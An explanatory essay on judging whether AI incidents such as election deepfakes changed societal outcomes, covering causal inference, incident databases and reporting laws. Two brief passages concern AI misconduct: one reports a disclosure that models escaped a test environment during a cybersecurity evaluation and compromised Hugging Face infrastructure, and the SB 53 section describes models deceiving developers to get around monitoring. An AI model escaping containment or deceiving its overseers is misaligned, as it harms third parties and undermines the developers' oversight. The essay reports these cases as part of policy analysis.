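# Attributing Societal Outcomes to AI Incidents: What Election Research Can Teach Incident Reporting

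## What it means to say that an AI incident changed an outcome

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property, institutions or the environment. Examples include wrongful arrests after a faulty face match, fatal crashes of self-driving cars and telephone scams that use a cloned voice. Accounts of these events often link the incident to a societal outcome, which is a result measured across a whole population, such as the winner of an election, a country's suicide rate or the price of a share. Whether the incident changed that outcome is a hard question about cause and effect. Statisticians and medical researchers have worked out much of the reasoning needed to answer it, and political scientists have applied similar reasoning to campaign scandals, televised debates and late news stories.

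An invented example shows the difficulty. Joan Dunmore is running for governor of a state where a million people will vote, and the last polls show her tied with her opponent. Two days before the election, a recording spreads online in which she appears to promise a donor that she will close the state's rural hospitals. She never said it; someone made the recording with a voice-cloning program. The same day, a newspaper correctly reports that her campaign owes back taxes. Dunmore loses by 497,000 votes to 503,000, and by the next morning commentators are saying that she lost because of AI.

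### Four claims in one sentence

The commentators' sentence contains four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | In the Dunmore example | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | A voice-cloning program produced the recording | Analysis of the audio file, a confession, or records from the company that runs the program |
| Someone suffered immediate harm | Voters heard Dunmore say something she never said, and she spent two days denying it | Testimony, and a record of how the recording spread |
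| The outcome moved by some amount | Her share of the vote was lower than it would otherwise have been | An estimate of the share she would have won without the recording |
| The result would have been different | She would have won | The same estimate, precise enough to compare with a margin of 6,000 votes |

Immediate harm means harm to the people or institution in the event, here Dunmore and the voters the recording deceived. The first two claims concern events that left traces, so an investigator with enough access can often settle them. The third compares Tuesday's count with what the count would have been without the recording, which has to be estimated. The fourth needs a much more precise estimate, because showing that the recording hurt Dunmore doesn't show that it hurt her enough to change the outcome.

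People slide from the early claims to the later ones partly because they use the verb "cause" for all of them. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm involving AI, includes among its examples of incidents a facial recognition system that "causes an innocent person to be arrested" and a trading algorithm that "causes a market 'flash crash'". The arrest is an immediate harm, and an investigator can trace the steps from the face match to the arrest. The crash is a movement in prices across a whole market in which many other traders were also acting, so the claim that the algorithm caused it needs evidence of the third or fourth kind.

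The archive's working rules are more careful than that list. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, which is the but-for test. It adds that a system can play an important role without being the sole cause, and that the archive holds public allegations and does not rule on each of them. An entry for the Dunmore recording would therefore document the first two claims as allegations and would not address the other two.

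### The counterfactual and the effect

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the incident had not occurred. The effect is the difference between the outcome that did occur and its counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set this out in a notation that built on the work of a fellow statistician, Donald Rubin. Take one unit of study, which may be a patient, a school pupil or an election. Let Y(t) be the outcome if the unit meets the cause of interest, and Y(c) the outcome if the same unit meets the alternative. Then:

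effect = Y(t) − Y(c)

Only one of the two outcomes happens for any given unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

In the example, Y(t) is 49.7 percent of the vote. If Dunmore would have won 49.9 percent without the recording, its effect was a loss of 0.2 points, and she would have been beaten anyway. If she would have won 50.1 percent, the effect was a loss of 0.4 points, and she lost the governorship because of the recording. A decisive effect is one large enough to change the result, not only the margin. Here, the recording would have had to make more than 3,000 voters switch to her opponent, or more than 6,000 of her supporters stay at home. The two scenarios differ by two voters in a thousand, and the official count is the same in both. Y(c) could even have been below 49.7, if the fake angered more voters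 than it fooled and so helped Dunmore.

Holland saw two ways around the problem. One is to assume that nothing relevant differs except the cause. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure the switch did it, because the room was dark a moment ago and nothing else seemed to be changing. That assumption is reasonable for lamps but not for elections, where other things keep changing. The other way is to estimate an average effect across many units, by comparing those exposed to the cause with those that were not. Holland warned that where effects vary a great deal from unit to unit, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about. Good evidence that fake recordings reduce candidates' support by half a point on average would not show that this one reduced Dunmore's by half a point.

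Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some other cause. "Without the recording" and "without AI" are different alternatives. Suppose that a rival's aide made the fake and, lacking the software, would have hired a voice actor to do the same job by Sunday night. The recording may then have had a large effect on the vote while the AI had almost none. Anyone who says that AI changed an outcome has to say which alternative they mean, which commentators seldom do.

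### Exposure, base rates and confounders

Three further ideas help in estimating a counterfactual, which nobody can observe. The first is exposure, meaning how many people the AI system or its output reached, or how much it was used. For Dunmore, it is the number of voters who came across the recording before voting. Two million plays would be a poor measure of this, since some came from other states, some from people who had already voted by post, and some from reporters replaying it. Low exposure limits how large an effect can plausibly be, but even high exposure does not establish that there was one.

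The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the relevant population regardless of the incident. Roughly half of all candidates who are level in the polls on election day lose, with or without a fake recording, so Dunmore's defeat is by itself very weak evidence that the recording had an effect. A commentator who ignores the base rate treats an ordinary defeat as something that needs a special explanation. Choosing the population takes some judgment. Researchers estimate the likely size of an effect from a set of comparable past events, called the reference class, and "candidates level in the last polls" is a different class from "candidates who faced a damaging story in the last three days".

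A confounder is another cause of the outcome that is linked to the incident, so an observer can mistake its effect for the incident's. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a doctor who tends to prescribe one of two treatments to the sicker patients. Those patients then do worse, so the treatment looks harmful even if the two are equally good. In Dunmore's case, the true story about back taxes broke on the same day as the false recording. If her support fell between Saturday and Tuesday, each story accounts for an unknown share of the fall, as does anything else that happened that weekend.

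Comparing many elections does not remove the trouble. Holland showed that, if the effect is the same for every unit, the apparent effect in a simple comparison breaks into two parts:

apparent effect = true effect + difference between the groups that would have existed anyway

A researcher might find that candidates targeted with forged recordings averaged 46 percent of the vote, while other candidates averaged 50 percent. The four-point gap may overstate the effect of the recordings, because forgers may prefer candidates who are already in trouble. If the targeted candidates would have averaged 47 percent without the forgeries, the recordings account for one point and the other three come from differences that already existed. Random assignment removes such differences on average, which is why experiments provide strong evidence, but forgers do not choose their targets at random.

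### Claiming too much and claiming too little

Overclaiming means stating a larger, surer or more decisive effect than the evidence supports. "Dunmore lost the election because of AI" is overclaiming if the evidence shows only that the recording was fake and widely heard. Underclaiming means stating or implying that there was no effect when the evidence could not have shown one, or when it points to one. "The recording made no difference" is underclaiming if nobody has studied its effect. Writers who are tired of hype are prone to underclaiming, which can look like caution.

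Much underclaiming comes from treating "there is no evidence of an effect" as if it meant "there is evidence of no effect." Researchers may have no evidence of an effect because the effect is zero, because their study was too small to detect one, or because nobody did a study. Evidence of no effect can come only from a study that could have detected an effect.

Even trained researchers easily mistake a failure to detect an effect for evidence that there was none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference they considered worth finding. It found no significant difference, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even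 though their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. A study's smallest detectable effect is the smallest effect that its size and design make it likely to detect, and a finding of no effect means little without it. A survey of a thousand voters has a sampling error of about three points either way, so it could not detect the 0.4 points that would have decided Dunmore's race.

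Wrongly concluding that something had no effect can do as much damage as exaggerating its effect. Altman and Bland recalled the early trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials found a statistically significant benefit, but the trials combined showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because so many individual trials had looked negative.

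Discussion of AI and real elections shows the same confusion. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told a parliamentary committee that its researchers had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-made disinformation meaningfully affected election results in 2024. This describes what the researchers found and does not rule out an effect. The institute gave two reasons to expect small effects: there was little such content compared with other misleading material, and its audience often already agreed with it. Those reasons count against a swing of several points, but they do not exclude a swing of a fraction of a point in a close race.

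Others have made stronger claims. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), a news item from a British engineering institution about earlier work at the same institute, opens with the claim that AI content "did not meaningfully impact" the results, though its headline reports only a lack of evidence. The Munich Security Conference, which runs an annual forum on defence and foreign policy, called the impact so far "negligible". Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes. This is a claim about the forecasts, and it can be right even if the true effect was somewhat above zero.

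In UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024), the Turing Institute's Sam Stockwell said there was a lack of evidence that AI had "changed the course of an election result". That wording covers only decisive effects and leaves open whether AI had smaller ones. Stockwell also said that researchers urgently needed better access to data from social media platforms, and poor access is a common reason for a lack of evidence.

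### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Statisticians treat "What did the recording do to Dunmore's vote?" and "Why did Dunmore lose?" as different problems, though the questions sound alike. The first is about the effects of a cause, and the second is about the causes of an effect. The distinction is at least as old as John Stuart Mill. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) quotes him as writing in 1843 that effects of causes are "far more accessible to our study" than causes of effects.

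Holland thought that any theory of causation should begin with the effects of causes, because that question has a precise meaning even when the answer is hard to measure. Asking for the causes of an effect has no natural stopping point. People may say that bacteria cause a disease until somebody finds that the toxins they produce are responsible, then that certain chemical reactions are, and so on. Dunmore's defeat is similar. The recording, the tax story, her hospital policy and the national mood may all have contributed, and in a race this close several of them could each have been enough to change the winner. Proving that the recording was decisive would not show that the tax story wasn't, so their shares of blame need not add up to 100 percent.

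Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens took up this second kind of question in *Why Ask Why?* (2013). In *Reverse Causal Questions* (2013), the political scientist Pepinsky applied their point to that year's general election in Malaysia, writing that the question of what explains an election "does not in general have a well-defined answer", even for someone with all possible data. Gelman and Imbens still saw value in asking, because the search for an explanation can reveal patterns that existing models fail to reproduce and lead to new hypotheses that researchers can test in the forward direction. For an AI incident, asking "why did this happen?" is a good way to identify the recording as a possible cause, but estimating its effect is a separate task.

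The question that incident reports raise most often falls between these two, and it is whether a particular cause produced a particular effect. Dawid and Musio call this attribution. They note that most statistical problems involve inferring an unknown event, whereas in attribution both events are known and only the link between them is in doubt. Their example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women alleged that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to establish general causation, meaning that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then specific causation, meaning that it did so in their own cases. The court found that they had not shown general causation for the three lower doses. It was willing to consider general causation for the highest dose, but the two women whose cases it examined closely could not establish specific causation, and Pfizer won.

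The same two problems arise with AI incidents. Research on many recordings might show that late fakes can lose candidates votes without showing whether this one did so for Dunmore. People also usually ask whether an incident changed an outcome only after a striking result. Had Dunmore won by 6,000 votes, few commentators would have spent Wednesday discussing the recording, though it might have lost her just as many votes. Records that start from bad outcomes will therefore tend to include incidents that look decisive and miss those that had the same effect in races nobody examined.

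### Why elections are a useful model

Elections are unusually useful for studying these problems. Officials count the votes, so researchers know exactly what outcome they need to explain. Polls taken before and after a campaign event show, at least roughly, how opinion was moving. Scholars have also debated the effects of single events for decades, and their mistakes are documented.

The 2016 American presidential election shows both the attraction and the limits of claiming that one event changed an outcome. In *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, a review for the country's association of opinion researchers, Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues report that Donald Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a combined 77,744 votes, or 0.56 percent of the votes cast there. When the margin is that small, even minor factors become plausible explanations for the result.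 Trump's name was listed above Hillary Clinton's on every ballot in Michigan and Wisconsin, for example, and they estimate the advantage of being listed first at about a third of a percentage point. About 13 percent of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week, and they broke heavily for Trump. Any event that week could therefore have reached many undecided voters, but many other things could also explain how they voted.

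The polls were an imprecise way to tell them apart. National polls came within about a point of Clinton's lead in the popular vote, which is good by historical standards, but that error was still larger than the margin that decided the three states, where polls had shown Clinton ahead. Kennedy and colleagues, a committee of thirteen with raw data from several polling organisations, set out to explain why the polls had missed and referred readers who wanted to know why Trump won to other sources.

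## What AI incident databases and reporting laws say about cause

The committee that studied the 2016 polls had raw survey data. People studying the effects of an AI incident on an election, or on anything else, usually have much less. They start from an entry in a public archive of news reports or, less often, from a report that a law required a company to file. Whoever produced that document already applied a rule about cause, and that rule limits what anyone can conclude from it.

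### How an event gets into the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the most comprehensive collection of AI incidents to date, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents documented in 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), which took the figures from a tracker built on AIID data. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) had counted 962 incidents a year earlier, so the archive grew by about 42 percent in twelve months. In the AIID, a report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is the summary that editors write from one or more reports about the same event.

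In the second version of their guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to answer before they create an incident record. Joan Dunmore's invented case shows how the questions work.

1. Is there a specific event? A general trend or a criticism of a product doesn't qualify. The Dunmore recording appeared on a known day and concerned a known person, so it does.
2. Is an AI system identifiable? Editors need not know the product, but a source has to establish that AI was involved. The verdict of a detection tool may not be enough by itself.
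3. Is the AI system causally implicated? It must have helped to produce the harmful event. An event at an AI company, or a leak of data collected to train a model, does not count for that reason alone.
4. Is there harm or credible near harm? Somebody or something must have suffered a consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience. Damage to a reputation counts, and so does political harm.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source has to support the essential facts, and editors must be able to express the remaining doubt without speculating.

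Editors settle the third question by applying the but-for test to the specific harm. In Dunmore's case, that harm is the false promise voters heard in her voice, not her defeat. Passing the test therefore does not mean that Dunmore would be governor if not for AI.

The test is hard to apply even to the immediate harm. Read strictly, the AI fails it if a voice actor would otherwise have done the impersonation. Atherton and McGregor avoid this result by counting the deliberate use of AI to impersonate someone as one way a system can be implicated. Editors also seldom know what an attacker would have done without the AI. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) concede that the causal question is counterfactual and that its answer can be "unattainable". They do not see this as a reason to stop recording incidents, since similar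 doubts have not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

Near harms also depend on a counterfactual. If a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice, editors can record a near harm, assuming the customer would otherwise have sent the money. They usually record nothing when a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

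A system that passes the test is "implicated", even if it was not the main cause. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that the word does not mean that the developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. This threshold is sensible for an archive meant to help people avoid repeating failures, because a contributing cause is worth knowing about, but it gives no basis for ranking the AI system against the other causes.

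### How editors word a record

Editors then write a title and a description of about 500 characters. The guide ties the wording to the status of the claim:

| Status of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| A source alleges it, or a lawsuit is pending | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| The company admits the event but no wider wrongdoing | State the event directly, and stay cautious about contested causes |
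| A court or regulator has formally found a violation | State the finding directly |
| The parties settled without an admission | Keep calling the wrongdoing alleged |
| People dispute whether the material is AI-generated | Attribute the judgement to whoever made it |

The cautious adverbs show that a statement comes from someone other than the editor, but not how good that person's evidence is. "Reportedly" can describe a careful forensic analysis or a local reporter's hunch, and readers have to open the attached reports to find out which.

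The guide also has no rule specifically for claims about election results, death rates or markets. Editors must avoid conclusions that go further than their sources, but if a newspaper asserts that the recording cost Dunmore the governorship, a title saying that it "reportedly cost" her the election would comply with that rule. Other rules discourage such a title, because editors should state harms concretely, leave out analysis and resist a source's rhetoric. A careful editor would mention only the impersonation, but the guide leaves this to the editor's care.

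For political material made with AI, editors look for a specific use of the material and a documented bad consequence for a person, an institution, a political process or what the guide calls the "epistemic environment", meaning people's ability to find out what is true. Memes, attack images and ordinary campaign advertising do not become incidents merely because they are misleading or offensive. A false AI-generated video about a candidate that leads to an official complaint is an incident, but a clearly labelled parody usually is not. A general worry about fakes in politics may be better filed as a concern than as an event.

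Under this rule, the archive does not have to record every fake image of a politician or show that a fake changed votes. But it often records a fake because of the reaction to it, such as a complaint or a denial. An official complaint usually means that somebody was upset, but it is a poor measure of how many voters changed their minds. A fake that persuaded people in a private messaging group without drawing a complaint could have affected the vote more than one that was recorded.

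The finished title for the Dunmore incident might be "AI-Generated Recording Reportedly Impersonated Gubernatorial Candidate Joan Dunmore Two Days Before Election". The description would add what the voice said and that she denied it. The structured fields would name the developer if known, the person who used the program, the harmed parties and the systems involved. This is a useful record of involvement and immediate harm, and anyone can check the attached evidence. It has no field for the size of an effect, rival causes such as the tax story, or the base rate.

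Atherton and McGregor tell researchers that the archive is not a census of AI harm, that it has no denominator for calculating rates, and that an incident's title is not a finding of technical causation. They add that a lack of records for a country or industry is not evidence that nothing happened there.

### Harms with no identifiable event

If a source presents a harm only as a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, editors file it as an "issue", a category for hazards and for harms that have "yet to occur or be detected". It stays there until somebody can trace the underlying cases.

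In an invented example, economists obtain anonymous records from dozens of lenders and compare those that adopted an AI model with similar lenders that did not. Among 100,000 women whose applications went through the model, 12 percent were refused, compared with 10 percent at the other lenders. If the two groups of lenders are alike, the model caused about 2,000 extra refusals, but nobody can tell which of the 12,000 refused women would otherwise have received a loan. Editors would probably file the study as an issue because it has no named lender, date or traceable decision. If one woman told a newspaper that a named bank's model wrongly turned her down, they could file that as an incident.

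For societal outcomes, this order is backwards. The economists have estimated a counterfactual and an effect, while the woman has an allegation about a single case that may be impossible to prove. The study doesn't fit the definition of an issue well either, because the harm has already happened and somebody has detected it.

There are still good reasons for the rule, because incidents can't be meaningfully counted in an archive that mixes events with population estimates. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one suicide, and twelve for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Two of the 2025 entries accounted for almost all of the increase.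 One summarised a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other summarised an assessment of chatbot characters on several platforms.

The rule also has exceptions. A lawsuit on behalf of many people can reveal a continuing incident, and a bounded use of a system on an identifiable group can qualify without a list of names. Still, the 2026 wording looks narrower than earlier practice. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that editors indexed harms spread across thousands of people, even when no individual had clearly suffered. Their example was an entry about YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the 2020 result.

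The rule therefore undercounts diffuse harm in any tally of incidents alone. The study of lenders stays in the archive, but such a tally leaves out the 2,000 women. The size of the shortfall across the whole archive is unknown. Hoffmann lists harms that rarely appear as single incidents, including damage to education from overreliance on AI, the effects of AI companions on human relationships, and the consequences of AI's energy use.

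Diffuse harms can sometimes be traced. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record the incident because the families were identifiable and had case files, although nobody could say exactly when it began or ended. The scandal also brought down the Dutch government. The cause of that societal outcome is unusually clear because the ministers gave the scandal as their reason for resigning, whereas voters give no joint statement explaining an election result. Even so, the evidence links the resignation to the scandal as a whole, including the officials' conduct, and not to the algorithm alone.

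### Other databases and labels

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers incidents from news coverage. Its definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" listed harms, including injury, breaches of human rights and harm to communities. "Indirectly" allows a long causal chain between the system and the harm, and the definition has no but-for test to limit it. The monitor also contains many duplicates and stories that combine several cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they got eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing the duplicates and combined stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

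The AIAAIC Repository, an independent collection of incidents and controversies, defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and that "causes or potentially causes harm". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this definition includes potential harm, as the AIID's does and the OECD's does not. The requirement that an event be sudden fits a crash better than years of biased decisions. Because the event must also become public, a count based on this definition will rise when journalists pay more attention, even if the amount of harm stays the same.

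CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) states a stricter causal requirement. It requires an entity that suffered harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and harm that is "directly linked" to that system's behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* lists the questions that CSET's annotators answered about each case. One is whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the adverse outcome, and the permitted answers are yes, no and maybe. "Yes" means that the harm *may* not have occurred if the technology had acted differently. That is easier to satisfy than the AIID's test, in which the harm *probably* would not have occurred in the same way.

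The CSET scheme separates harm to a specific, identifiable entity from harm to a class of people. Dunmore is an identifiable entity. The voters who heard the recording are a class, and a change in their behaviour would affect that class without having a particular victim. The annotators' instructions also state that misinformation is often not harmful in itself but can lead to harm. That description fits a fake recording but does not establish whether harm followed.

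Two annotators judged each case independently and could answer "maybe" when they were unsure. The work was slow. According to CSET, its staff annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Those labels cover roughly a fifth of the incidents in the AIID as of March 2026, and no incidents from the past two years.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers a different part of the causal chain, the technical reasons a system failed. Annotators mark each suggested cause as "known" or "potential", attach the passage of the news report they relied on and explain their reasoning. Of all these schemes, GMF makes uncertainty about cause easiest to see, and later editors can upgrade a "potential" cause when better evidence arrives. By 2024, however, annotators had applied it to only 188 incidents. It is also of little use for classifying deliberate misuse.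 The program that cloned Dunmore's voice worked as its makers intended, so there is no technical failure to label.

Researchers at MIT use a language model to make up for the shortage of annotators. In their AI Incident Tracker, the model classifies every AIID report, rates the severity of harm in ten categories and lists possible causes. It tagged about half of the incidents as intentional and identified deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the systems involved. The researchers report that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

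That level of agreement is good enough for sorting more than a thousand entries, and it shows that the model classifies news reports much as an expert would. The causes could still be wrong, because the model and the experts depend on the same reports, which may be wrong or incomplete. The MIT team advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative. When an incident has a possible societal outcome, readers could also mistake a high political-harm score for a measurement of an effect on voters, when it is a judgement about a news story.

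### What gets lost on the way to a database

A harm becomes a database entry only if it passes through five filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and capture. Each filter loses different harms.

Detection means noticing the harm. People notice crashes, but a job applicant whom a biased program ranked two-hundredth may never learn that anything went wrong. Automatic monitoring by companies only partly solves this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for catching near misses, though other high-risk fields routinely collect them.

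Attribution means that somebody connects the harm with an AI system. Conspicuous uses of AI are the most likely to be attributed. A voice clone that is never detected never enters a database as a voice clone, so the most successful deceptions are among the most likely to be missed at this step. Attribution can also err in the other direction, for instance when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise, reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved.

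Even after people notice a harm and connect it with AI, someone still has to write it down in enough detail to be useful. Victims of fraud may tell nobody, and attackers do not report their failures. Company logs may have captured too little or been destroyed. Paeth and colleagues conclude that some information would be permanently missing even if the law required reporting.

Disclosure means releasing the record outside the organisation that holds it. The AIID's editors have tried to encourage developers and the organisations using their systems to explain what went wrong by tagging official responses to incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only 48 of the 962 incidents had an official response, and that the share among new incidents since the tagging began was 5.8 percent. Outsiders therefore rarely get the account that would most help them trace a cause.

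Their study also shows that the reaction to an incident reveals little about its cause or size. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and used the system drew few or no formal responses, even though it was clear who was responsible. Incidents with no known developer or user, most of them deepfakes, prompted the strongest demands for action and new laws. The study also found tentative evidence that organisations that suffered harm got more substantial responses than individual users did. The sample of responses is small and comes from an archive with strong biases, but it is enough to warn against inferring an incident's effects from the reaction to it. When a legislature bans election deepfakes after a scandal, the ban shows that the scandal alarmed its members but is no evidence that the deepfake changed any votes.

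Capture means finding the public record of an incident and admitting it to the database. Atherton and McGregor expect English-language stories, wealthy countries, famous companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented, and the archive to miss more of what happens to marginalised groups, inside private organisations and in routine administration. Hoffmann adds that the AIID reflects the media's current interests, so recent entries probably contain too much deliberate misuse of generative AI. Harm from systems that work as designed but do not suit the place where they are used is likely to be underrepresented.

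Losses compound across the five filters, which can distort comparisons between types of harm. In a hypothetical example, there are 1,000 crashes and 1,000 cases of unfair screening by hiring software. If 90 percent of the crashes pass each filter, about 590 reach the database. If 30 percent of the hiring cases pass each filter, about two do. The database would then contain hundreds of crashes for every hiring case, although the two harms were equally common.

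The same selection affects claims about elections. A fake aimed at a well-known candidate in a close race will pass every filter easily, while fakes in dull local contests may fail several. The remaining entries are those where a decisive effect is easiest to imagine, so they make AI look more influential in elections than the full set of cases would. Because cases are missing, a short list of known fakes is also weak evidence that there were few.

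### What reporting laws require

Laws that require companies to report incidents differ widely in how sure a company must be about the cause before it has to report.

| Rule | What is reportable | Causal judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one |
| OECD reporting criteria (not binding) | Incidents under the OECD's definition | The reporter states whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor |
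| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models | Varies by type of incident |
| US crash reporting order | Crashes of vehicles with automated systems in use shortly beforehand | None |

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of several listed harms. These harms are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or ten days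 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

"Reasonable likelihood" is rightly a low bar, because a regulator who waited for proof would hear about dangers too late. But the company that sold the system makes the first judgement about whether the system was to blame, and it has an interest in the answer. The 15-day limit does not fully remove this conflict of interest, because it starts when the company becomes aware of a "serious incident", which by definition is an event that the AI system led to.

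The scope is also narrow for anyone interested in societal outcomes. A changed election result is not on the list of harms, though an incident that affected voters' rights might come under fundamental rights. The Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence an election or how people vote. A general voice-cloning program doesn't have that purpose, so its provider would probably have nothing to report under Article 73 if a recording like the Dunmore one appeared in Europe. Sidhu and colleagues note that some scholars want mandatory reports of all incidents, because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. This would mean more work for companies and for the authorities that must read the reports.

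The legal position is unsettled. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (26 September 2025) opened a consultation on draft guidance and a draft reporting template for Article 73. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but a later Commission proposal to amend the Act still listed it as under preparation. General enforcement of the Act did begin on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months, to December 2027 (Brinsa, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, 2026). Since Article 73 binds the providers of high-risk systems, it probably has little practical force until then.

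Providers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI disclosed to that office that in July 2026 its models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

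Under the Commission's templates, a company first describes what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, then gives the definitive root cause in a final report. The OECD's 29 criteria for incident reports, published in 2025, call for more analysis from the outset. The person filing the report states whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, can choose categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

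Separating direct causes from contributing factors improves on a single box marked "caused by AI", but it doesn't show how much a factor contributed. A contributing factor could account for nearly all of a harm or almost none of it, so a reporter who ticks that box for the Dunmore recording hasn't indicated whether it moved 30 votes or 30,000. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that a company may not know the answers early in an investigation. It may then enter guesses that look like findings if the form has many compulsory categories, or write a paragraph with no information in it if the form asks an open question with little guidance.

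California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines four types of "critical safety incident". Three require harm and a causal connection to it: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that "results in" death or injury, harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model "causing" death or injury. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

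The fourth type involves a causal claim about the future rather than the past. This lets the state hear of a danger before anybody dies, but the developer has to judge how much the risk has risen, with no event to check that judgement against. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition for its own law, which takes effect in 2027.

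Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither state requires developers to publish their reports, and that the EU authorities that receive reports have no mandate to pool or publish them. These laws may therefore help regulators learn more about causes without adding much to the public record that researchers depend on.

### A reporting rule with no causal test

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration took another approach. An order it first issued in 2021 requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use at any time during the 30 seconds before impact. Nobody has to decide whether the system caused the crash. For example, if a speeding driver hits the back of a driverless taxi waiting at a red light, the taxi's operator may have to report it.

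The resulting file includes many crashes that the automated system did nothing to bring about, so the total is not the number of crashes that automation caused. But a company cannot keep a crash out of the file by concluding that its system was not at fault. The 30-second window also covers cases in which the system handed control back to the driver just before the collision, which a rule about the moment of impact would miss. The file is therefore a better starting point than news reports for estimating how often such vehicles crash, although the estimate also requires data on how far they drive. Mengesha and colleagues place vehicle crash filings in their highest tier of evidence, alongside registries of drug side effects.

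Regulators can write such a rule for cars because the system's use and the harm occur within seconds of each other, often in a vehicle that logs both. By contrast, the program that cloned Dunmore's voice had finished running before any voter heard the recording, and those who heard it voted later and in secret.

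## Counts, exposure and base rates

A driverless taxi company that triples its fleet will probably report more crashes, even if each car drives more safely than before. The same problem affects every count of AI incidents, because the count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

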